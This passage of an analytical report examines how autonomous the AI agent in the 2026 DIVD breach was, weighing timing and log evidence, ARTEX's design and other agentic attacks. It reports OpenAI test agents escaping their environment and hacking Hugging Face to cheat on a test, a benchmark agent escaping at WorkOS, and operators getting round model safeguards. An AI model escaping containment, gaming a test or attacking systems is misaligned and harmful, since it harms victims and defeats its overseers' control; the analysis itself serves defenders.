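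The strength of the attribution to ARTEX depends on what DIVD matched. ARTEX code on DIVD's servers would be strong evidence, though it could have come from a renamed version such as ScopeWeaver. A general resemblance to other ARTEX attacks would be much weaker evidence. By November, the name had become almost a generic term. Lahousse reports that the British National Cyber Security Centre described attacks with such frameworks as synonymous with ARTEX that month. On 23 November the Shadowserver Foundation, which scans the internet for security risks, counted about 4,200 publicly reachable installations of 15 such frameworks. On most days ARTEX accounted for around 70% of the installations it found. ARTEX would therefore be the best guess for an unidentified agentic attack, but that guess would be wrong fairly often.

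The British centre said that the weaknesses exploited in these attacks were not new and that the tools gave attackers no new abilities, only more speed and persistence at low cost. The DIVD breach does not fit this pattern well, because the intruders used two flaws that nobody else was known to have found. This does not rule out ARTEX, since an operator could have supplied the flaws, but it makes DIVD's grounds for its claim more important.

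If the identification of ARTEX is right, it considerably strengthens DIVD's case, which in September rested on how the intruders behaved. ARTEX is designed to let agents plan and carry out an attack after an operator sets a goal, so its presence would make it almost certain that an agent was involved. How much the operator intervened would remain unknown, because people can also steer ARTEX at important moments.

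### What the press changed

Press reports disagree about when the agent took over. Clubic, writing before DIVD had named Zammad, described an attack that an autonomous agent carried out "in part". It reported that the attacker exploited a flaw to get in and then handed the rest to the agent, but it put the handover in the French conditional, which journalists use for unconfirmed claims.

DIVD's statement of 30 September gives the agent an earlier role. It said that the two flaws allowed "the attackers" to hijack sessions, run code and go from Zammad's own account to root in seconds because of the agentic part of the hack. This could mean that the agent sped up the whole sequence or only the final move to root. WATTBA's November article supports the first reading, because it describes the agent taking over the administrator's session before the attacker gained root.

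The two versions could both be true if a person found the flaws, prepared the way in and started the agent, which then reacted when the administrator logged in. DIVD's phrase "the agentic part" allows for other parts that were not agentic. Help Net Security's headline is harder to reconcile with this account because it states that an AI agent used the zero-days to breach DIVD. WATTBA switches between "the attacker" and "the agent" from one sentence to the next, so its choice of word is not good evidence of who did what.

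Xataka made a different change. After describing the password spraying that spoiled the interception, it added that no human attacker would do such a thing. DIVD had called the mistake dumb, but its remark about what a human wouldn't bother to do was about the notes in the scripts. That remark is reasonable, whereas human attackers often undermine their own attacks. El Comercio's Peruvian article *¿Qué pasa cuando la IA ataca a quienes nos protegen* softened the claim, saying a human would hardly do it, but credited it to "the experts".

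Xataka also compared the agent to an erratic robot vacuum cleaner let loose on DIVD's servers. El Comercio, whose article follows much the same order, described an uncontrolled machine and an attack without a clear direction. DIVD used "sloppy logic" to describe how the agent got from one step to the next. An agent can pursue a definite goal badly, and this one gained administrator rights in Confluence and Jira, the programs in which DIVD shares documents and tracks projects. The agent's clumsiness is also not evidence of what its operator wanted. At the start of October, Help Net Security wrote that it was unknown whether the breach was part of a larger attack or a test of what an agent could do.

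## Merlon Security's caution and what the traces can prove

Merlon Security, which investigated the breach for DIVD, was more cautious than DIVD about how independently the agent had worked. The Dutch broadcaster NOS reported Merlon's view on 25 November, the day the full account came out. Merlon thought the pace of the attack and almost 22 hours of uninterrupted activity suggested that AI agents had worked without direct human supervision, but that the evidence did not prove it.

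### What Merlon left open

Merlon's reservation was about human supervision of the AI agents. It did not dispute that the attacker had used them, and the reconstruction it published with DIVD describes an agent writing its own scripts. In its public list of cases, DIVD likewise claims only that "DIVD was hacked in an attack involving AI agents."

In September, DIVD's main claim was that the agent decided each next step itself. That can also be true of a supervised attack, in which someone watches the agent, ready to stop it, but never needs to. DIVD could therefore be right that the agent chose the steps even if Merlon was right that nobody had shown the operator to be absent. The two claims conflict only if DIVD meant that no person played any part once the attack had begun.

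There was a similar disagreement over how much people had done in an attack on government systems in Taiwan. According to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government*, the Israeli security company Dream described a system of several agents that planned and corrected its own campaign with minimal human steering. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs called the attack a hybrid of conventional hacking and AI agents.

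Merlon's caution deserves some weight because the company was working for DIVD and had no obvious reason to weaken its client's claim. Merlon also had little to compare the case with, as WATTBA reports that the company knows of almost no other complete public investigation of an attack with AI agents. Without a set of well-documented attacks, some supervised and some not, an investigator can't say how often each kind leaves traces like those at DIVD.

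### How long the attack lasted

Press reports give different lengths for the attack, probably because they measure different things. NOS reports almost 22 hours of uninterrupted activity, while WATTBA reports that the attacker was inside for 26 hours. WATTBA also reports that DIVD took 19 hours to act after its first alarm and another nine to close off all access, which makes a little over 28 hours from the break-in. The figures are consistent if the attacker worked steadily for 22 hours, still had access for another four, and DIVD closed the last way in about two hours later.

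If the steady activity began soon after the break-in, it ended about three hours after DIVD started to respond. DIVD may have cut the agent off, in which case the 22 hours don't show how long it could have continued.

How much the figure proves depends on the longest pause that Merlon still counted as uninterrupted activity. If the attacker never paused for more than a minute, one person directing every step could hardly have eaten, let alone slept, but pauses of up to an hour would have left time for both.

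### The signs and the rival explanations

The main alternatives to an unattended agent are a fixed script, a person running code that a language model wrote, and an agent working while a person watched. The table compares how well each explanation fits the reported signs.

| Sign | Fixed script | Person running model-written code | Agent with a person watching | Unattended agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
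| Comments that justify the attack | Fits if a model wrote the script | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Session taken over within 1.3 seconds | Fits | Fits if the code was already running | Fits | Fits |
| Quick changes of method after unexpected results | Poor fit | Poor fit | Fits | Fits |
| 990 different scripts in about a day | Poor fit | Possible for a team | Fits | Fits |
| Almost 22 hours without a break | Fits | Possible with shifts | Fits, especially with shifts | Fits |

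The comments are good evidence that a model wrote the scripts, but they don't show who or what ran them, or when the model wrote them. A programmer can have a model write a script weeks before an attack.

Comments in a script would be more informative if they referred to something the intruders had found in DIVD's network minutes earlier, because the model must then have received that result during the attack. A person could still have copied the result into a chat window, so the time between the discovery and the new script would matter.

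Model-written documents also appear in attacks that a person clearly directed. ITmedia's Japanese article *2週間の侵入作業を10時間未満に圧縮 AIエージェント“フル活用”の攻撃の全貌* describes a case that the research team Unit 42 published on 2 September. A human attacker set the goal and gave the work to agents, which did in under ten hours what would normally take a person about two weeks. The attacker left behind a technical audit of about 80 pages on the victim's weaknesses, and Unit 42 listed neatly structured text files among the signs of an agent.

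### What speed can show

Unit 42 has also measured how much faster attackers issue commands when they use an agent. It published its findings on campaigns with autonomous agents in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026), the day before DIVD published its full account. *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) reports more than ten such campaigns between July and September. In each, the attackers first planted a web shell, a hidden page for running commands on a web server, and then handed the attack to an agent.

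Unit 42 measured median gaps of 23.9 seconds for human attackers and 1.4 seconds for agents. Lahousse notes that Unit 42 did not link the attacks it timed to any particular framework, so the 1.4-second figure is a benchmark for agents in general, not for ARTEX specifically.

Over 22 hours, a person entering one command every 23.9 seconds without a break would issue about 3,300 commands, while an agent entering one every 1.4 seconds would issue about 57,000. These totals only illustrate the gap between Unit 42's two rates and are not DIVD's figures.

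Even as an illustration, 57,000 is probably too high. A median is the middle value, so a few very long gaps hardly change it, but they greatly reduce the total number of commands. Suppose an agent leaves nine gaps of 1.4 seconds and then waits 100 seconds for a scan to finish. The median gap is still 1.4 seconds, but the average is 11.3 seconds.

One of Unit 42's own cases shows a difference of this size. Faisal reports that an agent was active for 140 minutes over two days and ran about 800 unique commands, an average of one every 10.5 seconds. At a steady 1.4 seconds per command, it would have run 6,000. Repeated commands, which the count leaves out, may explain some of the difference, and waiting time presumably explains the rest.

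Other measurements give very different totals for the same 22 hours. The Russian article *Скорость автоматизированных атак растёт* (2026) reports security company CrowdStrike's estimate that agents can run about 1,500 commands an hour, while a person usually manages a few dozen.

| Rate | Average time per command | Commands in 22 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 42's median for human attackers, kept up throughout | 23.9 seconds | About 3,300 |
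| Unit 42's median for agents, kept up throughout | 1.4 seconds | About 57,000 |
| CrowdStrike's estimate for agents | 2.4 seconds | 33,000 |
| Unit 42's attack with 140 active minutes | 10.5 seconds | About 7,500 |
| Unit 42's campaign of 12 days and 8,000 commands | 130 seconds | About 600 |

The 12-day campaign has the lowest rate because it includes every pause. An agent that pauses for days can look slower than a busy person, so a total or an average is weak evidence of whether a person or an agent was at work. The Jerusalem Post's headline, *AI cyberattacks are 1600% faster than humans, Palo Alto Networks reveals*, does not reflect this. The typical gap was about 17 times shorter with an agent, but whole attacks did not necessarily finish 17 times sooner.

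Hundreds of different commands a second or two apart would rule out a person typing them, but not a script, which can run commands even faster because it doesn't have to wait for a model to pick the next one. The similarity between DIVD's 1.3 seconds and Unit 42's 1.4 means little, because DIVD's figure is the reaction time to one event, an administrator logging in, whereas Unit 42's is the median of many gaps.

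A slower pace would not have ruled out an agent either. *Скорость автоматизированных атак растёт* also describes an attack on one of Amazon's decoy systems in which an agent did everything itself in 12 minutes and 42 seconds. The decoy recorded 94 events, about one every eight seconds.

### Adaptation and endurance

Adaptation is the best evidence against a fixed script, because no programmer can foresee every peculiarity of an unfamiliar network. In a July case that Unit 42 observed, an agent whose first attempts failed searched for other known flaws and moved on to more valuable ones, according to IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign*.

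People adapt too, so the speed of each adaptation matters. *Скорость автоматизированных атак растёт* reports CrowdStrike's finding that, in a campaign against medical organisations in Argentina, an agent changed tactics 29 seconds after a defence blocked its first attempt. An experienced hacker could sometimes react as quickly, but a person relying on a chatbot would find it harder because they have to copy the error, wait for an answer and run the new code. If DIVD's logs contain dozens of sensible reactions to surprises, each within a few seconds, both a fixed script and a person with a chatbot become very unlikely explanations.

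The 990 scripts are weaker evidence for the same conclusion, because someone could have prepared a large collection in advance, and several people with chatbots could produce hundreds in a day. Any scripts containing details that the attackers could have learned only inside DIVD's network must have been written during the attack, and a large number of these would make a prepared collection implausible.

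The attacker's endurance is weaker evidence of an AI agent. SC Media's *Why human-speed defense has failed*, a commentary on the July attack on Hugging Face, argues that no human attacker could have kept up that agent's volume of activity for days. The agent carried out more than 17,000 actions, most of which achieved nothing. A single person attacking DIVD would have had to work for almost 22 hours, which is possible but unlikely at a high and steady pace. Two or three people taking turns could have managed it, and a script could have run for much longer.

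The time of day doesn't settle the question either. WATTBA says the attacker entered in the evening, so the agent worked through the Dutch night. But 22 hours include most of the night in every time zone. A lone operator anywhere would have had to stay awake or leave the agent unattended for a while, whereas a group could have taken turns watching it.

### Why a watched agent looks like an unattended one

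None of the signs in the table clearly separates an unattended agent from one with a person watching. Someone who only watches leaves no trace in the victim's logs. If they occasionally type an instruction, it usually goes into the agent's own software, and the victim sees only the commands the agent then sends.

An instruction might still show indirectly, for example if the agent suddenly dropped a promising lead for no visible reason or abandoned a mistake it had been repeating for an hour. Such a change would suggest that someone had stepped in, but a model can also change direction on its own. The victim's logs can therefore make human intervention look likely, but they can hardly rule it out.

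This helps explain why Merlon could find the evidence suggestive and still not conclusive. A sign favours one explanation over another only to the extent that it is more common under the first. In probability theory, the odds after seeing a sign are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the sign if the agent was unattended ÷ chance of the sign if someone was watching)

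Comments in a script are about equally likely whether or not someone is watching the agent, so the ratio is close to one and the odds hardly change. A 22-hour run is stronger evidence that nobody was watching, because a watched agent might well stop when its operator goes to bed. If, for illustration, 90% of unattended agents and 30% of watched ones would run that long, the ratio is three. Someone who began with even odds would then end up at three to one, or a 75% chance that nobody was watching. That is a real shift but far from proof, and it depends on two percentages that nobody has measured.

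The agent's password guessing spoiled its own interception. This may be weak evidence against close supervision, because an attentive operator who understood the attack would probably have stopped the guessing. It is even weaker evidence against an operator who checked in every few hours or did not understand what the agent was doing.

The speed of an attack is also poor evidence that the operator was absent, because a fast and well-organised intrusion may owe a good deal to a capable person. In its report on the September case, Unit 42 concluded that an attacker who understands how to deploy advanced agents can greatly speed up an attack.

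### Records that could decide the question

DIVD's most useful record would be a complete list of the attacker's commands with exact times. It would show whether the pace changed, as it did in Unit 42's cases when people handed over to agents. It would also show whether the attacker paused before risky steps, which could mean the agent was waiting for approval, and whether those pauses grew longer at certain hours.

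Chertoff Group's *Inside the OpenAI–Hugging Face Agentic Breach* describes how Hugging Face used its own AI agents to reconstruct the timeline of an attack from a full log of the attacker's actions, about 17,600 events. The operator of the attacking agent also became known. SC Media attributes the intrusion to an agent that OpenAI was testing, which broke out of its research environment and hacked Hugging Face to cheat on the test.

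DIVD and Merlon have at least part of such a log. They could time the session takeover to a tenth of a second and count the scripts, and DIVD had enough log data in September to build its log-checking tool. The record may be incomplete, because the intruders had root on the helpdesk machine and could have altered or deleted its logs. According to WATTBA, DIVD has switched off and rebuilt all the systems in its data centre, so later investigators will depend on the copies it made beforehand.

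The operator's server would be much better evidence of human involvement. It could hold the original instructions, any later ones and the times when someone logged in. Unit 42 obtained this kind of material in its July case because the agent accidentally made its own home directory public. IT Brew reports that the investigators could then read the configuration files and the attacker's instructions to the models. They found a mixture of autonomous and manual work against more than 460 targets, and could confirm that three of them had been exploited.

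Analysts can learn even small details of an operation from the attacker's server. Lahousse describes how the security company SOCRadar analysed a server used by a French-speaking criminal called BabidiGhost. His agent had attacked 19,979 installations of the data analysis program Metabase and taken over 1,093 of them. According to the attacker's own accounts, the language model cost about 27 dollars.

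There is no public sign that DIVD or Merlon had access to the operator's server. They don't know which language model the attacker used, which suggests that they had no access, because the server's settings would normally identify the model. WATTBA reports that DIVD has filed a criminal complaint. Police, unlike private investigators, can seize a server or ask another country's authorities to do so, but WATTBA does not report that they have done either.

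The company supplying the model might hold a third useful record. Its logs could contain the model's inputs and outputs, along with the account used and the times. Investigators could then look for messages from a person among the results that the software returned automatically. A long series of automatic results with no human message would be strong evidence that nobody had directed those steps, although someone might still have been watching.

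No such logs are publicly known for the DIVD attack. Investigators would first have to identify the model and the company that supplied it. If the operator ran a freely available model on their own computer, no outside company logged the exchange, and the only copy may be on that computer.

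## What a human operator may have done

Even an agent that works unattended for 22 hours needs someone to install it, connect it to a language model and start it. That person may also have chosen DIVD as the target, found the two zero-days and made the first entry. The word "autonomous" is too broad to show how much of the attack was a person's work, so it is more useful to ask separately who did each of these things, who set the goal and who decided the later steps.

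### How ARTEX divides the work

If DIVD is right that the attack software was ARTEX, the software's design indicates part of what a human operator would have done. Microsoft published an account of ARTEX on 25 November, the same day as DIVD's own. According to Infosecurity Magazine's summary, the operator chooses the systems to attack, and a "goals model" breaks the job into objectives that the software can check. Planning agents and working agents then repeatedly explore the target, choose an approach and carry it out. A reporting agent keeps the operator informed.

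The operator also picks the language model. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* quotes an FBI alert of 13 November that names DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi among the models ARTEX can use. Shivam writes in *ARTEX explained* that a dashboard lets the operator watch the agents, review their findings and intervene. The operator therefore has to make several decisions at the start but may not have to make any afterwards.

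Check Point Research, the research arm of a security company, found ten ARTEX installations whose databases were exposed by mistake, which let it read the operators' instructions. According to IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026), most operators set a goal and then did little more than check progress, ask whether a target had been compromised or occasionally change priorities. In one campaign to steal cryptocurrency, the agents produced 400,791 messages on 292 objectives, about 1,370 per objective, with no further prompting. The campaign earned nothing, and the agents sometimes mistook an ordinary "success" reply from a server for a successful theft.

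Other operators are more involved. Help Net Security reports CrowdStrike's finding that Vapor Panda, a group linked to China, used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days, with a person steering its agents at the key decision points. Because the same software can run with or without a person making the key decisions, identifying it is not enough to tell whether a person made them in the DIVD breach.

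Check Point's ten cases are weak evidence that operators are usually absent. The sample is small, and it is probably unrepresentative because people who leave their own databases open may also be the ones who watch their agents least closely.

### The five decisions at DIVD

| Decision | Public evidence | Who probably made it |
|---|---|---|
| Target | ARTEX works within a scope that the operator defines | A person, either by naming DIVD or through a wider scope that included it |
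| Goal | ARTEX needs a goal from its operator; the stolen data fits many goals | A person, but what the goal was is unknown |
| The two zero-days | Nobody else was known to have the flaws; the intruders combined them within seconds | Unknown |
| First entry | Press accounts conflict | Unknown |
| Later steps | Pace, changes of method and 990 scripts | The agent; whether anyone supervised it is unknown |

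The answers about the target and goal assume that DIVD identified the software correctly and that the agents stayed within their assigned scope. In other cases, agents went beyond the scope they were assigned.

An operator may have had no particular interest in DIVD. Someone with a working attack on Zammad could have listed every Zammad server they could find, including DIVD's helpdesk. A deliberate choice is also plausible, since DIVD's files describe flaws that other organisations have not yet repaired. Traces of the same attack at unrelated Zammad users in September would suggest that DIVD was one target among many. WATTBA names no other victim, but an attack using two zero-days can go unnoticed for months at organisations that do not monitor their systems closely.

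The stolen data hints at the attacker's goal. According to WATTBA, the attacker took the titles of about 41,000 helpdesk tickets and almost 49,000 email addresses. Only 4,121 of the addresses belonged to individual people, which explains the lower figure of "more than 4,000" in other reports. This looks like what an agent would take if loosely instructed to collect whatever seemed valuable. The data would also be useful to someone planning to send false warnings in DIVD's name.

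DIVD says the attacker did not take data on vulnerabilities that were still secret, although the attacker could access some old emails about vulnerabilities and some lists of vulnerable systems. Secret vulnerabilities may still have been the goal, because DIVD may have cut off the attacker's access before the agent finished.

The origin of the two zero-days is the largest gap in the record. An AI could have found them. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* reports that during the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents found a previously unknown flaw in the software that separated their test from the internet. Zammad is open source, so a person or an agent could have studied its code for weeks without touching DIVD's server. ARTEX is a less obvious candidate, since Microsoft stressed that it relies on common, existing tools and techniques.

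DIVD said that the two flaws together led to root "in seconds", which suggests that somebody had the method ready. An agent discovering an unknown flaw on a live server would normally fail many times first. But a person could have prepared the method, or an AI that a person had set to the task, or a seller who had nothing to do with the attack.

Clubic and Help Net Security differ on whether the attacker or the agent first broke in. If the attacker did and then handed over to the agent, the breach would match the campaigns that Unit 42 described, in which attackers prepared the access themselves. If the agent did, it would match Check Point's cases, in which ARTEX agents found and exploited flaws with little or no further direction. The quick takeover of the administrator's session does not show which happened, because either a person or an agent could have set it up before the administrator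 logged in.

DIVD has much better evidence on the later steps, and it has published specific reasons to think the agent made the decisions only for those steps. Merlon Security's doubt is about the same steps. ARTEX's dashboard makes that doubt more concrete, because an operator can easily use it to follow an attack for hours and change its priorities.

### Who has used ARTEX

ARTEX began in July 2026 as a tool for *penetration testing*, in which security specialists look for a system's weaknesses by attacking it with the owner's permission. On 7 October, CrowdStrike reported that an attacker had used it against a South Korean finance company. The developer withdrew the code from GitHub the next day. The Vanguard USA cites a report by The Record that identified the developer, known online as Autumn-27, as Li Puhua, a Chinese security engineer, who denied responsibility for crimes committed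 with the tool.

The withdrawal did not stop copies from spreading, and a commercial version, ARTEX PRO, is on sale. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the security company Infrawatch had found more than 130 variants by 24 November, and that the number of ARTEX servers rose sharply in early November.

ARTEX's users have little in common. Microsoft lists four groups linked to China (Salt Typhoon, Crystal Typhoon, Storm-0940 and Storm-3358) and two linked to North Korea (Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet). Criminals have used it to steal cloud passwords and attack cryptocurrency exchanges. Amazon's decoy systems recorded one operation that stole the access keys of paying AI customers and used them to run the models that searched for more keys. Security researchers also use ARTEX for its original purpose.

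Anyone could download ARTEX for free in September, so its use at DIVD implies little about the operator. The operator must have heard of it within eight weeks of its release, been able to set it up, and had access to a language model, possibly through someone else's account. The FBI says that people "with minimal technical expertise" can run complex attacks with it.

The zero-days suggest that the operator was better equipped than a beginner, since few beginners have two unknown flaws in the same product that together give full control of a server. The operator may have had the skill to find the flaws, the money to buy them, or a capable AI to search Zammad's code for them. By late 2026 such an AI search no longer required a state's resources, so the flaws are weaker evidence of an expert than they would have been a few years earlier.

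ARTEX's Chinese origin is weak evidence that its operator was Chinese. After a recent break-in at the CIA and two other American intelligence bodies, two insiders told The New York Times that early signs, including the suspected use of ARTEX, pointed to China, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *CIA gehackt, vermoedelijk met gratis Chinese AI-tool Artex*. The article adds that the investigators do not know who was responsible and that anyone could have downloaded the tool. At DIVD, a Chinese phrase from the program's code would likewise reveal only the developer's language.

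Identifying the language model would not settle the operator's nationality either, because an attacker of any nationality could choose a Chinese model for its price and convenience. Chinese models dominated in the ten installations that Check Point examined, and the DeepSeek Flash family was the most common. The FBI attributes their popularity with attackers to their abilities, low cost and lack of visible safeguards when the user presents the job as a penetration test. IT-Online describes an operator who switched from Anthropic's Opus 5.5 to more permissive Chinese models when Opus's safeguards intervened.

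### Whether the breach was a test

The operator may not have meant to attack DIVD. On 1 October, Help Net Security raised the possibility of a test. It also mentioned findings by the research laboratory Transluce that agents had probed websites for weaknesses during ordinary data retrieval. An agent can therefore start behaving like an attacker without being asked to hack anything.

This suspicion was reasonable in the autumn of 2026, because the intruder at Hugging Face in July had turned out to be a set of OpenAI models taking an internal test. When Hugging Face published its statement on 16 July, it did not yet know which model was behind the intrusion, and wrote that the attacking system appeared to be built on software for security research. OpenAI published an account five days later.

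The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off safeguards it normally applies so that it could measure the models' full ability. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s powerful AI agents ran amok and hacked multiple services* reports that the agents also entered four accounts on other public services while trying to get into Hugging Face, where they guessed the answers might be. The agents chose their victims themselves while working on a task that people had set.

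Other companies' tests had gone wrong in a similar way. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) links three of the summer's incidents to test environments run by Irregular, a security company whose clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. An Irregular spokesperson said that an incident with a Meta model came from the same environment problem that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. A single faulty set-up could evidently let models from more than one company reach real systems.

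An agent might also have chosen DIVD without a hostile person picking the target. If it was being tested on software flaws, it could have inferred that an institute specialising in them had files that would help it answer, much as OpenAI's agents made a guess about Hugging Face. No public evidence shows that this happened, and such a search would not easily explain the large collection of email addresses.

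Such a test is still possible now that ARTEX has been named, in November, but an accident like OpenAI's is less likely. A large AI company would usually evaluate its models with its own software or a specialist supplier's, rather than a ready-made framework like ARTEX. An independent researcher, though, might well want to measure how good ARTEX is.

WorkOS, which makes tools for software developers, found on 30 October that someone had extracted data from an internal sales application. A researcher had been running a benchmark with ARTEX, and the company said the agent had "escaped its isolated testing environment", Help Net Security reports. According to Menow's *Un agent IA a accédé aux données de WorkOS*, an independent forensic company compared the researcher's records with WorkOS's logs and matched the times and requests. The link between the researcher and the WorkOS breach is therefore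 well supported, but nobody has published how the agent got out.

The notes in the scripts at DIVD do not help to show whether the operator was a criminal or a real tester, because a criminal who wanted to get round a model's safeguards would also tell the agent that it had permission.

As time has passed, it has become less likely that an honest test caused the breach by accident. OpenAI identified its models within about a week of Hugging Face's announcement, and WorkOS could confirm the source of its breach a week after discovering it. Someone running such a test on 21 September would have had records of the agent's activity and, within days, news reports of a matching break-in at DIVD. At the end of November, WATTBA still named no responsible person. An amateur might have kept quiet out of fear, but a company would have had good legal and reputational reasons to come forward.

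The operator may have just obtained a new attack tool and two zero-days and wanted to test them on a real organisation. That would explain why the attack was noisy and had no obvious aim. It would still be an attack, because the operator would have directed the agent at a victim who had not agreed to the test. The public evidence is not enough to distinguish such a trial from an ordinary attempt at theft.

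### How one attack can earn two labels

Whether the attack on Taiwan's government was autonomous was also disputed. Dream called it fully autonomous, while the ministry called it a hybrid of conventional hacking and AI agents. Security Arsenal, a security company's blog, describes eight coordinated agents that worked for about four days.

Considering the five decisions separately resolves much of the disagreement. If people chose the government network, built the group of agents and gave it a goal, the ministry had grounds to call the result a hybrid. Dream also had grounds to call the intrusion autonomous if the agents then found their own way through the network. Some of the dispute may still be about facts, because "conventional hacking" suggests that people also carried out steps themselves. If they did so after the agents had started, the intrusion was not "fully" autonomous by any definition.

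Google reported in November on a system that found and exploited flaws without human intervention. This claim is stronger than DIVD's because it includes finding the flaws, which nobody has publicly attributed to the agent at DIVD. But "without human intervention" describes what happens after the system starts. A person could still have built the system, chosen its targets and decided what to do with the results. Google's researchers, quoted by Help Net Security, describe the wider trend as "threat actor adoption" of such frameworks, which implies that people start the process.

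OpenAI's staff did not instruct the agents to attack Hugging Face. The agents chose that target, found a way out of the test and decided the later steps, although people had set the task and removed the safeguards. These agents were more autonomous in choosing a target than an ARTEX agent that attacks a server its operator has listed.

The public evidence on the DIVD breach fits a description in which an AI agent took over an administrator's session, wrote its own scripts and decided its own steps for most of a day. It also fits one in which a person installed a free attack program, gave it a goal, a target and perhaps two secret flaws, and left it to work. A journalist who read only one of these descriptions would probably write about either a machine that hacked DIVD or a criminal with a new tool, depending on which one they read.

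### Who was responsible

No public account identifies the person or group behind the attack on DIVD, which is a separate question from how autonomous the agent was. If someone chose DIVD as a target and set an agent to attack it, that person is responsible for the break-in even if the agent made every later decision. The agent's independence may affect how much of the damage the operator foresaw, but the attack would still be deliberate.

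A tester who lost control of an agent would instead be responsible for inadequate precautions. The important facts would then be whether the agent could reach the internet, which safeguards the tester had removed, and how soon anyone noticed. OpenAI had tried and failed to restrict its agents' outside connections.

The developers of the tools were less directly involved in the attack than its operator. ARTEX's author published the program for authorised tests, and anyone who uses it in an attack ignores that condition. Critics can reasonably ask whether it should have been free to everyone, but publishing it did not involve choosing DIVD as a target. The company behind the language model may have known even less about the attack, especially if the operator ran a downloaded copy or used a stolen key.

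A criminal who got caught could also falsely claim that the agent had escaped during a failed experiment, and the commands in DIVD's logs might look the same either way. The operator's own records would make the claim easier to check, because they could show whether the scope entered into ARTEX before 21 September contained only a test machine, which would support the claim, or included DIVD's address, which would contradict it.

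## Whether the agent's autonomy changed the outcome

DIVD received an alert within 15 minutes of the break-in, but nobody examined it for seven hours, according to press reports of the institute's November account. An intruder has little need for speed when nobody is trying to stop it, so the delay makes it harder to tell what the agent's autonomy added.

The FBI and the Swiss and German cyber security authorities stress how fast, cheap and easy AI agents make an intrusion, while Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the security company Eye Security stress that agents mostly succeed where ordinary protection is missing.

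### Speed, cost and skill

In its alert of 13 November, the FBI reported that some ARTEX intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access (administrator rights or close to them) in under three hours. IBTimes Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* points out that these were the fastest cases, not the average. Help Net Security gives shorter times. Microsoft described an agent that went from searching GitHub for leaked login secrets to stealing data in five minutes. In a case from Google, attackers needed 15 minutes to get from one compromised account to deep system access. These times are measured from different starting points, and all come from striking cases, so they show what is possible but not what is usual.

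Agents also reduce the human effort that tedious attacks require. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* reports that, according to the FBI, ARTEX is particularly effective against systems that their owners overlook, such as supplier portals and old services. A human attacker may not want to spend an evening trying every forgotten login page of a medium-sized company. Lahousse reports that Microsoft counted more than 151,000 failed logins in a single campaign, with a peak of 2,900 a minute. A simple script can guess passwords at that rate too, but an agent can also use a correct guess immediately, without waiting for its operator.

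In campaigns where somebody counted the targets, attackers using agents got into only a small share of them. CrowdStrike confirmed that intruders were active inside nine of the more than 200 organisations that Vapor Panda attacked with ARTEX, or under 5%. BabidiGhost's agent took control of 5.5% of the Metabase installations it attacked. The Swiss cyber security centre said that attackers had succeeded in every agent attack it knew of, but it probably heard mainly about successes, because organisations are much more likely to report a break-in than a failed attempt, which they may not even notice.

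A low success rate is not very reassuring when attempts cost almost nothing. BabidiGhost's model costs were 27 dollars, or about two and a half cents for each installation taken over. The German authority BSI, which issued its warning on 26 November, is worried about attacks in such volume. Its president, Claudia Plattner, spoke of a possible avalanche of attacks. In a later interview, she said that security teams increasingly face several incidents at once and may no longer keep up, according to TVN24's *Firmy mogą nie nadążyć. Niemiecki urząd alarmuje w sprawie AI*.

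Defenders also have less time to install updates. According to ZDFheute's *BSI sieht höhere Gefahr für Cyberangriffe wegen KI*, the German interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, said that organisations had an average of 61 days to close a known flaw before attackers used it in 2024, but only eight days in the second quarter of 2026. They have no time when attackers use a zero-day, as happened at DIVD.

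### Old weaknesses

Britain's NCSC published guidance on agentic attacks on 24 November. It said the attack frameworks were exploiting easier openings, such as default or leaked passwords and badly configured systems, rather than new or known flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. The centre also said agents can find weaknesses within minutes that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*.

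The centre's annual review, which covers 337 incidents, supports this assessment. According to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them*, no use of AI that the centre observed in real attacks made a new class of attack possible. However, the review came out on 3 November, when attackers had been using ARTEX for only about three months.

Two of the autumn's larger cases fit the British description. Attackers using ARTEX stole data on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions that lacked basic protections such as a second login step. In Belgium, an attacker with an AI agent stole data on residents and staff of 82 Flemish municipalities from a company that worked for the municipalities. Lahousse reports that the company's administration page was accessible from the internet and had a weak password, its files were unencrypted, and nothing separated one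 municipality's data from another's.

A campaign against a European telecommunications company suggests that an AI agent can keep an attack going despite working security controls. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom*, the research group Malbear Labs describes an agent that ran into working security software at least twice during an attack that lasted more than two weeks. When the software blocked one method, the agent tried another without any instruction from its operator. When the software blocked a tool, the agent wrote a replacement. Eye Security's conclusion from an attack lasting several days, that AI agents work around missing or weak controls but do not break controls that are in place, therefore seems too simple.

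Eye Security's conclusion is still useful if "in place" means that no unguarded route bypasses the control. The telecommunications company had old, unrepaired software and a patient database that still used its default password, so the agent had other routes to try. An agent loses very little when an attempt is blocked, whereas a human intruder may lose patience or fear discovery.

Richard Horne, who heads the British centre, combines the two positions. According to Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review*, he said that AI has not invented new ways to attack, but that others can now find and exploit long-tolerated flaws at a previously unimaginable scale and pace. The two sides disagree in practice about how safe a reasonably careful organisation is. DIVD is a useful test because it had some standard protections and lacked others.

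### The alert that waited seven hours

The attacker entered in the evening, so most of the seven hours fell at night. DIVD had recently set up a team to monitor its network, but its volunteers mostly have day jobs, and monitoring helps little when everyone who could read the alerts is asleep.

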